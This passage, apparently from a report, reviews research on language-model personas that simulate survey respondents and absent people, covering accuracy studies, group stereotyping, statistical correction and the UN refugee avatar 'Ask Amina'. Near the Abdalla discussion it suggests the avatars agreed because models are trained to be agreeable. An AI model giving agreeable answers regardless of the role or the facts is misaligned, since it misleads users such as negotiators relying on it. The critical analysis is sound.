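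When there is too much material for one prompt, software can select the passages most relevant to each question, a technique called retrieval. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a Dutch panel that questions the same people year after year. The simplest personas contained 34 background facts. A second version added a written profile based on the person's answers before 2023, and a third also retrieved the earlier answers closest to the new question in wording or meaning. The versions with retrieval did best, but each addition raised the share of exact matches with the person's real answers by only a percentage point or two. Retrieval can also draw on documents instead of the simulated person's own answers. *Does the United Nations need agents?* (Albrecht, 2025) presents "Ask Amina", a simulated refugee from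 a camp in Chad whose answers draw on material that other AI systems collected.

All of these methods leave the model itself unchanged. Suh and colleagues instead trained models on survey results. Their collection, SubPOP, has 3,362 questions from two American survey series and about 70,000 pairs, each consisting of a group and the spread of its answers to one question. In training, the model receives the group and the question and gives a probability to each option. An algorithm then adjusts the model to reduce

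D = Σₐ p(a) × log[p(a) / m(a)],

where p(a) is the share of the real group that chose option a and m(a) is the model's probability for it. D is zero when the two match, and it grows quickly when the model gives a common answer little probability. If a group splits evenly between two options, a prediction of 60 to 40 gives a D of 0.02, and a prediction of 90 to 10 gives 0.51.

The trained models came closer to real opinion on new questions, including questions from a survey series they had not trained on. They also improved for age groups, which were absent from the training data, so they had learned more than a list of known groups and answers. But all the groups were Americans of recent years, and Suh and colleagues leave open how well the method captures opinions that change over time. The method also produces percentages for a group rather than a character that people in a meeting could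 question.

Training does not make up for a persona that lacks detail. Park and colleagues trained an open model on some participants' answers and tested it on other participants. The trained model did far better when the prompt included interviews and survey answers than when it included only demographics.

### Standing in for one member of a group

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) judge a simulated respondent by its effect on a group's decision, rather than by its answers, as survey researchers do. Their data came from online discussions in which three to five people in the United Kingdom considered a divisive political question. Each person wrote an opinion, an AI mediator drafted a statement that the group might agree on, each person criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained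 models to write the criticism in a participant's place. The participant still wrote the opinion, so the model replaced only half of her contribution.

One could test such a model by how closely it reproduces the participant's words. Jarrett and colleagues think that this test is too strict, because much of a person's phrasing has no effect on the result. It is also too lenient, because small differences can build up over several rounds. They look at the outcome instead. Let ω be the final statement and g(ω) how strongly a member of the group agrees with it. The model is a good representative if, for each member,

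E[g(ω) | the person takes part] = E[g(ω) | the model takes part],

where E is the average over the ways the discussion could go. The full definition requires this for every decision procedure in a chosen class.

In one discussion about a tax on large fortunes, a participant supported the tax but warned that wealthy people would leave if it was too severe. The larger trained model produced the same support and warning in different words. A smaller one also agreed with the draft but wrote only that it captured the issue well, so a mediator reading that reply would have had no reason to soften the tax.

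Estimated agreement with the final statement hardly changed when criticism written by the trained models replaced one participant's or the whole group's, but it fell when untrained models wrote the criticism. The most useful input was what the same person had written about other questions. Demographics alone were much less useful, and adding them to that writing made almost no difference.

A weak representative can also pass if the person it replaces has little effect on the outcome. When Jarrett and colleagues replaced only one criticism, they used a separate model to compare the final statements and found little difference between good and bad stand-ins, probably because unusual criticisms tended to have little effect on the mediator's output. Requiring equal outcomes under many procedures would guard against this, but the experiment used only one. The agreement scores also came from a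 model, not from the participants. Jarrett and colleagues accept that human endorsement is the firmest basis for calling something a representative, and they offer their models for simulation, not as replacements for people in real decisions.

Fulay and colleagues point out that most research on AI representatives tests them as delegates, by scoring them against what people say they want. Jarrett's test leaves more room for judgement, since the model may choose its own words. But a model that acted as a trustee and won the participant a better outcome than she would have got herself would fail, because the definition requires an equal outcome.

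### Which inputs exist for absent people

Most of the inputs these methods use are harder to obtain for absent people. The table compares a living respondent with an unreached group, the woman of thirty who wants to know what she will think at seventy, and someone not yet born. For the unborn person, every input is someone's assumption. Even if the instructor uses real survey answers, the instructor has to assume that they will still apply.

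| Input | Living respondent | Unreached group | Later self | Unborn person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population and weights | Census or survey sample | Partial counts and estimates | Not needed for one known person | Projection based on assumed births, deaths and migration |
| Demographic persona | Her own record | Profile of similar people | Birth date known; future health, income and family guessed | Invented by the instructor or the model |
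| Interview | Available if she agrees | None until someone reaches the group | Available only with her present self | Invented, if used at all |
| Survey answers for retrieval or training | Her own and those of people like her | Those of similar groups elsewhere | Her own so far, and those of people now aged seventy | Those of people already born, assumed to carry over |
| Documents | Her own writing | Mostly reports by outsiders | Her letters and diaries so far | Forecasts, plans and fiction |

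## How closely simulated respondents match living people

Researchers can score a simulated respondent only against someone who has answered the same question. The evidence on accuracy therefore comes from living survey participants, many of them American, who are usually far better documented than absent people. A model simulating a refugee in a distant camp or a citizen of 2060 is unlikely to do much better than these results.

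### Matching a person and matching a population

Individual fidelity is how often a simulated respondent gives the same answer as the person it simulates. Aggregate fidelity is how closely the distribution of simulated answers matches the distribution in the real population. Suppose five residents of the coastal town rate a planned sea wall from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour), and the council has two simulations of them.

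| | Ben | Carla | Dev | Ella | Finn | Average | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | |
| Simulation A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 of 5 |
| Simulation B | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 of 5 |

Both simulations reproduce the average. Simulation A doesn't reproduce the disagreement, so a council that relied on it would be unprepared for an angry public meeting. Simulation B reproduces the spread of opinion exactly, so the council would correctly expect two people in five to be strongly against the wall, but it wrongly predicts that Ben would argue for it.

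Predicting individuals more accurately can even make a model less accurate about the group as a whole. Suppose 70 per cent of tenants oppose the wall, and nothing on record distinguishes them from the tenants who support it. A model that answers "oppose" for every tenant is right about 70 per cent of them, but it wrongly shows the tenants as unanimous. A model that answers "oppose" for a random 70 per cent of tenants and "support" for the rest gets the split right, but it matches individuals only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent of the time.

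### Predicting a particular person's answers

Park and colleagues scored their interview-based simulations on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The participants themselves repeated only 79.5 per cent of their answers when they retook the survey two weeks later. Someone who gave the most common answer to every question would have matched 59.3 per cent of the participants' answers.

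Given only a person's demographics, Claude Opus 5.5 matched 60.4 per cent of their answers, barely better than always choosing the most common answer. It matched 69.4 per cent with the interview, and 72.8 per cent with the interview and the person's other survey answers. The last figure is about two-thirds of the way from the rate for the most common answer to the rate at which people repeat their own answers when asked again.

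People also cite a higher figure of 85 per cent from an earlier version of this work. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure is the simulation's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers. On that scale, the simulation with both interview and survey answers scores 92 per cent, but always giving the most common answer scores 75 per cent.

A conventional machine-learning method trained on other participants' answers to the same question did as well as the best prompted simulation (72.6 per cent). The language model did not need those answers, which is an advantage when the question is new.

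Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, got a favourable result without describing the respondents to the model. They showed about 3,000 Americans pairs of completed life stories, each a few paragraphs long, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. They randomly varied income, age at death, hardship at work and other details within 28 basic stories, and collected 31,272 choices. They then gave the same pairs to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 before publishing the survey, so the model could not have learned the results in training.

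Two people who saw the same pair of lives chose the same one 61 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a person about 66 per cent of the time when it answered directly and 68 per cent when it reasoned first. The model's answer was therefore a better guide to a person's choice than another person's answer was.

The explanation has a lot to do with how erratic people are. Those who saw the same pair again four weeks later repeated their choice only 74 per cent of the time. From this and the other correlations, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that people answer as if at random 30 per cent of the time, and that on average 80 per cent truly prefer the same story. The more popular story should then receive about

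0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71

of the choices. A respondent who always picked it would agree with a random person 71 per cent of the time. Another ordinary person would agree only 0.71² + 0.29² = 59 per cent of the time (the observed figure is slightly higher because some pairs divide people less evenly than others). GPT-5.4 beat the second stranger largely by choosing what most people prefer, and by doing so more steadily than people do. The researchers estimate that it identified the majority's preference in 86 to 92 per cent of pairs, though with standard errors of about 12 points.

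This is strong evidence that the model can predict the typical American, but weak evidence that it can predict a particular one. Telling the model a respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children did not meaningfully improve its predictions, and neither did adding the person's answers to eight questions about attitudes to work, money, risk and long life.

The model was also less accurate on how much of one thing people would give up for another. When it answered without reasoning first, its choices implied a value for long life, relative to income, about 45 per cent above the human one, a difference within the margin of error. When it reasoned first, it predicted choices better, but the implied value for long life was more than twice the human one. Without reasoning, the order of the two stories affected its choices about five times as strongly as it affected people's, and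 in the opposite direction.

Comparing a simulation with a demographic baseline is a stricter test than comparing it with another stranger. The baseline predicts a person's answers from how people of the same age, sex, education and so on usually answer. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) built one from two large surveys, using ten questions on American attitudes from one and 16 questions on values, put to people in 63 countries, from the other. They recorded how people with each combination of traits answered in half of the sample, then used those records to predict the other half's answers. Where too few people shared a combination, they used a broader group. They gave the same traits, as a persona, to four language models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of Llama).

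The best model only tied with the baseline on the American questions, and every model fell far below it on the international questions. Giving partial credit for near misses did not change the outcome. The table shows these results alongside those of the other two experiments.

| Questions | What the model knew about the person | Model's matches | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 on US attitudes | Demographics | 60.4% | Most common answer: 59.3% |
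| 150 on US attitudes | Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | Same person two weeks later: 79.5% |
| 10 on US attitudes | Demographics | 58.9% at best | Demographic baseline: 58.9% |
| 16 on values, 63 countries | Demographics | 27.7% at best | Demographic baseline: 38.8% |
| Choice between two lives | Nothing | 66–68% | Another person: 61% |

The baseline has an arguably unfair advantage because it has already seen thousands of answers to the question it predicts. An instructor can build it only with those answers, and then hardly needs a simulation. Still, the comparison shows that a demographic persona contains information the models failed to extract, especially outside the United States.

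The age of the models probably isn't the main reason. Chen and colleagues' four models are well behind the best of late 2026, but the much newer Opus 5.5 also gained almost nothing from demographic information in Park's experiment. Taday Morocho and colleagues tested two small models, and personas changed the share of exact matches only from 37.0 to 36.6 per cent in one and from 39.1 to 39.8 per cent in the other. Random guessing would have scored 27.3 per cent.

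### Matching a population and its groups

Models are much better at estimating how a whole population divides than at predicting individuals. Chen and colleagues measured the gap between simulated and real distributions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). When the models gave a probability for each option, the gap on the American questions was between 0.01 and 0.02, even though the same models had no advantage in predicting individuals. The gap was several times larger when the models had to pick one answer per persona.

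*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that its system estimated survey answers slightly more accurately than a conventional statistical model. The test covered only familiar kinds of question, held back from survey series that the system had trained on. Matching the real answers would have required moving 4.5 per cent of the system's answers to another option, compared with 5.1 per cent for the statistical model and 5.6 per cent for using the national result.

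Groups within a population are harder to simulate than the population as a whole. Wang, Morgenstern and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, argue that models describe demographic groups inaccurately and make their members seem more alike than they are. They support this with studies of four models that involved 3,200 human participants and 16 identities. A possible cause, which Abdel Haq and colleagues mention in passing, is that much of the text models train on carries little or no information about who wrote it. A model may therefore train on a lot of writing about a group without being able to distinguish what members wrote from what outsiders wrote.

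Chen and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that models exaggerate the differences between groups. Their measure, written η², is the share of all variation in answers that group membership accounts for:

η² = (variation between groups) / (variation between groups + variation within groups).

A small example shows that the two findings are compatible. Suppose three tenants rate the sea wall 1, 3 and 5 on a seven-point scale, and three homeowners rate it 3, 5 and 7. The group averages are 3 and 5, the two groups' ratings overlap, and η² is 6 / (6 + 16) = 0.27. Now suppose a model answers 3 for every tenant and 5 for every homeowner. Both averages are correct, but the answers no longer vary within each group, so η² is 1 and housing status accounts for all the variation in the simulated opinions.

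Political views accounted for about 1.5 per cent of the variation in confidence in banks in the real American data, but up to 67 per cent in the simulated data. For attitudes to gender roles, they accounted for about 10 per cent among people and 60 to 69 per cent in the models. Picking only the single most likely answer cannot fully explain these gaps, because the exaggeration also appeared when the models gave probabilities. The more capable models stereotyped at least as strongly as the smallest one.

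Park and colleagues found the same pattern and showed that richer input reduces it. Simulated answers had 70 per cent of the real spread when based on demographics, and 87 per cent with interviews and survey answers. The average correlation between a person's attitudes and their political ideology was 0.26 among the participants, 0.57 in the demographic simulations and 0.38 in the richer ones. In a test on 200 participants, the demographic simulations agreed with the person 61 per cent of the time and with a simulation that had no information about the person 75 per cent of the time. The older GPT-4o showed little of the compression that Park and colleagues saw in demographic simulations by Opus 5.5, so newer models are not necessarily better in this respect.

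Models do not always exaggerate the differences between groups. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of Lithuanian employees and changed one trait at a time. Switching the job role between managerial and non-managerial moved the answers by 0.49 standard deviations, compared with a difference of 0.46 between the real groups. Changing education moved them by 0.33, compared with a real difference of 0.44. The questions were about work and organisational change, which may attract fewer stereotypes than American party politics.

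Researchers can also barely measure how well a model simulates small groups. Taday Morocho and colleagues had only four farm owners in their sample. Adding personas raised one model's accuracy on them by six percentage points and lowered the other's by two, but four people are too few for either figure to be evidence about farm owners. The sample also included about 200 Black respondents and 1,500 white ones, enough for a rough comparison. With or without personas, both models matched Black respondents three to five percentage points less often than white respondents.

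### Patterns that connect one answer to another

A researcher may care more about how answers relate to each other than about any single answer. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used a 68-question survey of 263 employees from 2020. Employees with a more favourable attitude to change were more engaged in their work, and more engaged employees rated their own performance higher. Psychologists call the link between attitude and performance through engagement an indirect effect, and they estimate it by multiplying the two component links. An increase of one standard deviation in attitude went with an increase of 0.42 standard deviations in engagement, and an increase of one standard deviation in engagement went with an increase of 0.39 standard deviations in performance, so the indirect effect was 0.42 × 0.39 = 0.16.

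The models generally reproduced the direction of relationships like this one, but they also produced relationships that the employees did not show. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė checked seven other pathways where the human data gave no sign of an indirect effect, and the simulated data showed a statistically significant one on four of them. A sample of 263 can miss a weak effect, so some of the four might be real but weak. But a psychologist who had only the simulated data would have reported four indirect effects that the human data did not support.

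Each simulated employee's answers were also too coherent, varying less from question to question than a real employee's did (a standard deviation of 0.79, compared with 1.19). A simple classifier could tell simulated samples from real ones almost perfectly. Statistical models trained on simulated employees predicted real employees' scores less accurately than guessing the average would have.

The best of the 37 language models tested scored 0.81 on a combined measure, where 1 is a perfect match to the full human survey. A purely statistical method that copied other employees' usual answers and the correlations between them scored 0.82. The real answers of the 100 people the models simulated scored 0.89. The models included recent ones such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

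### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies compared models with different things. GPT-5.4 did better than a second person, while Chen's models did no better than a table of how similar people answer. Both results can be true of the same model, since the table also does better than a second person on most questions.

Accuracy also depends on the kind of question. Most people prefer a long, comfortable life to a short, hard one, so a good guess about the typical person is often right about the individual. On divisive political questions, the typical person is a poor guide, and the model has to rely on the details in the persona. Tigre and Souto note that in Argyle's original study, the correlation between simulated and real votes was above 0.9 across the whole electorate but about 0.02 for political independents in 2020. The model can predict a vote almost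 entirely from the party listed in a persona, and independents have no party to list.

Simulations are also more accurate when the subject is familiar to the model. Tigre and Souto cite work by Morris and colleagues in which simulated results came within about four percentage points of real ones on a divisive question that pollsters ask often, but were off by 10 to 18 points on new questions about immigration. Abdel Haq's stories were new to GPT-5.4, but their subject was familiar, because novels, obituaries and online discussions contain many judgements about which lives are enviable. The models did poorly across 63 countries, perhaps partly because they have seen much less text from some of those countries.

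Accuracy may also depend on how similar the model's information about a person is to what it has to predict. Park and colleagues suggest that survey answers predicted attitudes well because the two are similar kinds of data. In games played for real money, none of their prompted simulations came closer to people's choices than the sample average did, mainly because the simulations chose the most profitable option more often than people do. Tigre and Souto also report a study by Peng and colleagues in which models' predictions had an average correlation of only 0.20 with each person's later answers, even though the models had at least 500 of that person's earlier answers.

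All four factors tend to make simulations of absent people less accurate. Their personas contain little detail, their circumstances are often unfamiliar, and people frequently disagree about the decisions at stake. A simulation may still match their views when a question has a broadly shared answer, as the choice between lives did.

### Correcting simulated answers with a human sample

A biased simulation can still be useful if the instructor asks some real people and measures how wrong it is. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, tested a method for this called prediction-powered inference. It needs a large file of records without answers, such as a census, and a smaller random sample of people who have answered. If f(x) is the model's prediction for a person with record x, and y is a real answer, the estimate is

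(1/N) Σⱼ f(xⱼ) + (1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ − f(xᵢ)],

where the first sum runs over the N people in the large file and the second over the n people in the sample. The first term is the model's average prediction. The second is its average error, which the sample reveals.

Suppose the model predicts that 64 per cent of the coastal town's residents support the sea wall. The council surveys 200 residents chosen at random, and 46 per cent support it. The model had predicted 62 per cent for the same 200, which was 16 points too high. Subtracting this error from the prediction for the whole town gives a corrected estimate of 64 − 16 = 48 per cent, which is unbiased even though the model was badly wrong. The estimate is slightly higher than the survey's 46 per cent because the sample happened to include a smaller share of likely supporters than the town as a whole.

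The benefit over an ordinary survey is a gain in precision, and its size depends on how much of the variation in answers the model can predict. If that share is R² and the large file is big enough, a sample of n people becomes worth about

n / (1 − R²)

people. With R² at 0.1, the council's 200 interviews do the work of 222, and the standard error falls from 3.5 points to 3.3.

Wei and Zhu applied the method to 83 questions from two American surveys. For estimating averages, using the best language models was equivalent to surveying 2.6 to 2.8 per cent more people, or fewer than 30 extra people in a survey of 1,000. Using conventional machine-learning models trained on real answers was equivalent to surveying about 7 to 12 per cent more. Language models compared better where few real answers existed. In predicting how people rated their own health, GPT-5-mini did about as well as a conventional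 model trained on 1,000 responses.

Correcting a model's average error can make its estimates for some groups worse. Suppose the model overstates support by 10 points among men and 2 points among women, in a population with equal numbers of each. The average error is 6 points. Subtracting 6 from both estimates leaves the one for men 4 points too high and the one for women 4 points too low, which doubles the size of the error for women. Tigre and Souto cite work by Krsteski and colleagues in which a correction for the whole population cut the error for non-Hispanic white respondents by 45 per cent but raised the error for women by 58 per cent.

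The method also assumes that the sample and the large file come from the same population, and that refusals to answer do not distort the sample. If opponents of the wall tend to throw the council's letter away, both the measured error and the correction will be wrong. Tigre and Souto found that a more elaborate correction also failed in simulations where people's willingness to respond depended on the answer they would have given. Its 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true figure in at most 0.2 per cent of trials.

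Correcting a simulation of a group that nobody has surveyed requires surveying some of its members, who can then also speak for themselves. People born in 2060 cannot be surveyed yet, and a sample of people alive now would adjust the model to match the wrong population.

### Which uses the evidence supports

D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, argue that a simulated sample should not be called valid in general, because it can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. They distinguish predictive validity, which is close to individual fidelity; distributional validity, which is close to aggregate fidelity; and substantive validity, which means that analyzing the simulated answers leads to the same findings as analyzing the real ones. They decline to combine the three into one score, because a good result on one cannot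 make up for a bad result on another that the user needs.

Their own data support this. They took detailed profiles of more than 10,000 people across the European Union from a 2024 survey about artificial intelligence at work, and had four models answer as those people. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the smallest errors about individuals, but its answers on general attitudes had only 54 per cent of the spread in the real answers. GPT-4.1 mini made larger errors about individuals but kept 85 per cent of the spread. All four models put age and education groups in nearly the right order on general attitudes, but Grok 4.1 Fast made the differences between education groups more than three times too large. A user could therefore have learned from any of the four which groups are most favourable to AI, but not by how much.

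Accuracy on one topic did not carry over to a related one either, even for the same people described by the same profiles. On concrete uses of AI at work, such as monitoring staff or automated dismissal, all four models underestimated how favourable people were by between a quarter and two-thirds of a point on a four-point scale.

Companies such as Simile and Aaru sell simulated populations to clients who may want any of these things. Three of the researchers behind the interview-based simulations, including Park, co-founded Simile, though they designed the study and collected the data before the company existed. Their paper does not claim that simulated answers can replace human ones, and it recommends separate validation for anyone who needs the size of an effect, differences between subgroups or the spread of opinion.

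Commercial clients often want to know which group is most receptive to a product or message. Chen and colleagues found that their models would have picked the wrong group in about half of the American cases and most of the international ones. The models also overstated the gaps between groups by a factor of two to four. In up to 41 per cent of comparisons on the international questions, they showed a large division where real people barely differed.

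Political parties have begun to consider simulated focus groups, and Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab co-wrote "Fake Plastic Voters", a paper that sets out rules for them. In an interview for Karpas's *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (2026), he advises against using simulations to learn how voters make sense of politics, because models imitate average behaviour well but outliers badly, and outliers often change other people's minds. He is more relaxed about using them to test a message or a policy position, provided that the decision is minor and reversible and the simulated voters are realistic enough. He would accept them for internal brainstorming, but not for deciding whether to enter an alliance with another party.

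Researchers can check a use of simulated respondents in advance when the real people can be asked afterwards. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) examines their use for trying out survey questions before putting them to the public. The researchers gave simulated respondents a full set of real answers from 2025, had them answer 22 new questions, and registered the predictions before any human responses to those questions came in during 2026. A good score would justify using the method to try out questions for that survey, but it would be very little evidence for using the same simulated people to plan an election campaign.

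## Speaking for living people who are not in the room

Aid agencies and citizens' assemblies often have to make decisions before anyone has consulted the people affected. Two projects from 2025 used simulated respondents in their place. Eduardo Albrecht of United Nations University simulated a refugee and a militia commander, and Fulay and Roy simulated the people missing from a student assembly. In both cases the absent people were alive, and most of them could have spoken for themselves if asked.

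### A refugee assembled from documents

"Ask Amina" is a talking video avatar of a middle-aged woman in Metche, an overcrowded refugee camp in eastern Chad. Most of the refugees there are Masalit people who fled the war in Darfur. Albrecht wanted aid workers to ask the avatar what they would ask a refugee, such as whether she feels safe outside the camp, and get immediate answers without an interpreter. A companion avatar, "Ask Abdalla", represents a commander in the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group that many of those refugees fled, so that mediators can practise on it.

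Albrecht based each avatar on a separate collection of documents, not on an interview with a particular person. He built the collections with what he calls an "anthropologist agent", AI software that finds and organises material without step-by-step instructions. The collections contain several dozen surveys, reports and articles by UN agencies, research groups and charities. They also contain about as many cultural items, including folklore, religious texts, local news, social media posts and discussions among the diaspora. An OpenAI model writes Amina's replies in the first person from passages the system retrieves.

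People living in the camp probably wrote very little of this material. Albrecht notes that internet access in the region is severely limited and that combatants in Darfur have destroyed telecommunications, so much of the online material comes from nearby towns and from Sudanese people abroad. The avatar's first-person voice hides where the material comes from. In 404 Media's *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees*, a reporter asks the avatar how it came to the camp, and it names the town it fled and the month it left. These details are plausible for a refugee in Metche, whether they came from a document or the model made them up.

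### Sixteen out of twenty

Albrecht tested Amina on 20 questions from four sources that were not in its document collection. For each question he took the most common answer among real refugees and marked Amina right if it gave the same answer. It got 16 right, or 80 per cent.

| Source of the questions | People it describes | Questions | Marked right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition survey, November 2021 | Refugees in Chad | 4 | 2 |
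| Food-aid monitoring report, February 2021 | Refugees in camps in Chad | 3 | 2 |
| Norwegian Refugee Council article, January 2025 | People displaced from Sudan to Chad | 8 | 8 |
| UN refugee agency survey, autumn 2024 | New arrivals at two border crossings | 5 | 4 |

Twenty questions are too few to measure the system's accuracy precisely. If they were a random sample of everything an aid worker might ask, a score of 16 would give a 95 per cent interval of 58 to 92 per cent for the true accuracy. The real uncertainty is greater, because some questions nearly repeat each other. Two are about whether most of the refugees are women and children, and three are about whether the household lives on food aid.

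Twelve of the questions were yes-or-no questions, and the most common answer was yes for ten of them. A program that always answered yes would therefore have scored 10 out of 12, whereas Amina scored 8.

Two of Amina's four mistakes were arguably due to the test. Asked whether it had anaemia and whether it was vaccinated against measles, Amina replied that it had no diagnosis and no records, as a real refugee might. The other two are more worrying because both make the simulated family better educated than the typical real one. Amina said it had some schooling, although 77 per cent of the women had none, and that its children had attended school in Sudan in 2023, although 54 per cent of households said theirs had not. One would expect such mistakes from a simulation based on documents written by educated people, but two answers are too few to establish a pattern.

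Amina got all eight of the remaining questions right, but Albrecht's marking was generous. When asked which of four hazards it had met on its journey, Amina named three. Albrecht marked this right because the three included physical assault, the hazard that refugees reported most often, at 36 per cent. Another question was whether schooling, nutrition or medical care was the biggest challenge for children in the camp. Albrecht counted schooling as the correct answer because 83 per cent of children have no access to school, but that figure doesn't show that refugees would rank schooling above nutrition.

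The answers treated as correct may not be accurate for Metche. Seven of them date from 2021, before the war that filled the camp began, and five describe people who had just crossed the border somewhere else. Albrecht also acknowledges that he cannot know whether the surveys were in the model's training data. In one reply, Amina said that "nearly 90 per cent" of the refugees were women and children, which matches the published figure and is more precise than most people could estimate by looking around a camp.

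Albrecht suggests using such personas to decide which kind of aid is needed and to predict how people would respond to a planned project. For those purposes, the test is limited more by what its questions cover than by how many there are. Most are about conditions, such as where a family gets its food or whether it has borrowed money. A few call for a judgement, for example on whether food aid is sufficient, but none is about what refugees want others to do. An agency choosing between cash and food parcels would therefore learn almost nothing from this test about whether to trust Amina's choice.

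It would also get only one choice for the whole camp. In the survey 58 per cent of respondents had borrowed money, so Amina's "yes" counts as fully correct, and the score ignores the 42 per cent who had not. The marking rule measures neither individual nor aggregate fidelity, because it compares one simulated person's answer with the majority's. It also rewards the flattening of minority views that researchers have found in other simulations. Albrecht could simulate many different refugees instead, but he would then need to know how many people of each kind live in Metche.

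Albrecht calls the experiment preliminary and warns that Amina may answer the same question differently on another day. He assessed Abdalla only by reading transcripts, without scoring it. In a practice negotiation over aid convoys, the simulated commander took only three replies to welcome a monitoring scheme with community representatives and no soldiers. When Albrecht had the two avatars discuss what would improve life in the region, Abdalla praised Amina's perspective and endorsed safe spaces for women. Albrecht was surprised by how much they agreed and thought such dialogues might reveal common ground. But the avatars may have agreed because developers train these models to be agreeable, whatever role they play. A mediator who had practised with such an agreeable commander might be badly prepared for a real one, and Albrecht accepts that an inaccurate persona could teach negotiators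 the wrong approach.

### The objection that someone could ask them

In May 2025 United Nations University held a workshop to present the two avatars. *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action* (Albrecht, 2025) reports that one participant asked why anyone would present refugees as AI creations when millions of them "can tell their stories as real human beings". Others worried that the avatars would play down real suffering or distance officials from the people they were meant to help. The speakers listed in United Nations University's *AI agents in humanitarian action* were mostly data specialists and former aid workers, along with an army colonel. Their biographies mention no refugees or refugee-led organisations.

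Albrecht had anticipated the objection in his working paper. In some places, he argues, the alternative to personas is no data at all, because fighting or an epidemic makes a survey too dangerous or too slow. Where surveys are possible, interpreters are often untrained, and people may tell an aid worker whatever seems most likely to bring help. He therefore recommends personas mainly as a supplement, for instance to help draft a questionnaire or to double-check odd results.

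The argument is strongest for places that nobody can reach, but Metche is a poor example. Albrecht could test Amina only because agencies had surveyed refugees in Chad, in some cases a few months earlier. Nobody can check a simulation of people who cannot be surveyed, and its accuracy in eastern Chad may not carry over to them. A persona that draws on surveys can also repeat their errors. If refugees exaggerated their needs to an interviewer in 2024, a system that retrieves the resulting report will repeat the exaggeration.

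Calling the alternative "no data" is also slightly misleading, because the aid worker could read the documents. In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) makes this argument about a proposal to train a language model on an unconscious patient's emails and posts to predict which treatment the patient would choose. If the patient wrote something relevant, she argues, the family should see the original, with its date and context. If not, the model will still produce a confident answer in the patient's style, and the family cannot know that it is a guess. She would prefer software that finds the relevant passages and quotes them word for word.

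The same choice arises for Amina. An official with an hour to spare cannot read dozens of reports, so some software help is reasonable. But a search tool that quoted the reports would save nearly as much time without inventing a woman to present their contents. Albrecht's safeguards would partly do this. He wants users to be able to ask which documents a reply was based on, why the data was originally collected, and how the system reasoned from the data to the answer.

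He also recommends that refugee-led organisations from Darfur review and approve a persona like Amina, with real power to change it or direct its development. This would address part of the complaint about power, since refugees would have a say in how others portray them. But approval would not make the answers accurate, and an organisation that knows enough to correct Amina could often answer the official's question itself. The persona would save the organisation's members time mainly when many officials ask similar questions.

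### Missing stakeholders at a student assembly

Fulay and Roy gave their simulated people a smaller role, which was to remind student delegates whom they had left out when preparing questions for a panel of experts. Groups of four or five drafted questions for half an hour. A facilitator then showed them the simulated characters, and each group chose one and read its objections.

To ensure some disagreement, the researchers' prompts required at least one in every three characters to have little interest in sustainability, and told the model not to be "overly polite or positive". This was a sensible way to challenge a group of young environmentalists, but it means that a simulated shopkeeper's scepticism was no evidence that the local shopkeepers were sceptical.

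The delegates gave the exercise an average of 6.2, on what appears to be a seven-point scale, for sparking discussion of missing perspectives, and 5.6 for overall usefulness. The lowest score, 5.4, went to the questions the software wrote for its characters. Two questions on the delegates' final list for the panel clearly came from simulated business owners: whether smaller institutions could afford sustainable practices, and how the university's environmental policies might affect nearby small businesses. The delegates left out most of the other generated questions, and some complained that they were too general or repeated what the group already had. The generality was partly due to the prompt, which instructed the model to keep the questions "relatively general" and not too specific to the character's background.

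Fulay and Roy had no control group, so it is hard to tell how much the language model contributed. They suggest that a future experiment should compare the tool with ordinary role-play. A facilitator who asked what a shopkeeper would think of the plan might have prompted the same two questions. Delegates' reported empathy for people who disagreed with them rose from 4.8 before the assembly to 5.5 after the first day, but they had spent much of that day in other discussions.

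The researchers didn't show the characters to any business owners or maintenance staff, so the experiment doesn't show whether the characters represented them accurately. One delegate asked to hear from a simulated business owner because it seemed to represent "people like my mom", although the delegate could presumably have asked their mother directly. Another feared that the tool might stifle diversity in citizens' assemblies by becoming "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices". This delegate wanted the software to list missing points without attributing them to invented people. Others liked the life stories because they made an abstract concern feel like a particular person's problem.

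Fulay and Roy share the fear that organisers will put less effort into recruiting real participants once simulated ones are available. They add that a poorly written character could turn a group against the people it portrays. They propose basing characters on input from the community to make them more authentic. *Agora* (2026) describes a system of this kind, which uses real interviews to predict support for new policy proposals and to show the reasoning behind it. Somebody still has to find and interview people, but the interviews can then inform more than one meeting.

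### How well relatives do

Human surrogates are an alternative to simulated respondents. When a patient cannot make a decision, doctors usually ask a relative, or someone the patient named in advance, what the patient would have wanted. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review by David Shalowitz and two co-authors, combined 16 studies of how accurately surrogates predict patients' wishes. Patients said which treatments they would want in imagined emergencies, and their surrogates separately guessed the answers. Across 2,595 pairs, the surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate than next of kin, and earlier conversations about the patient's wishes did not improve accuracy.

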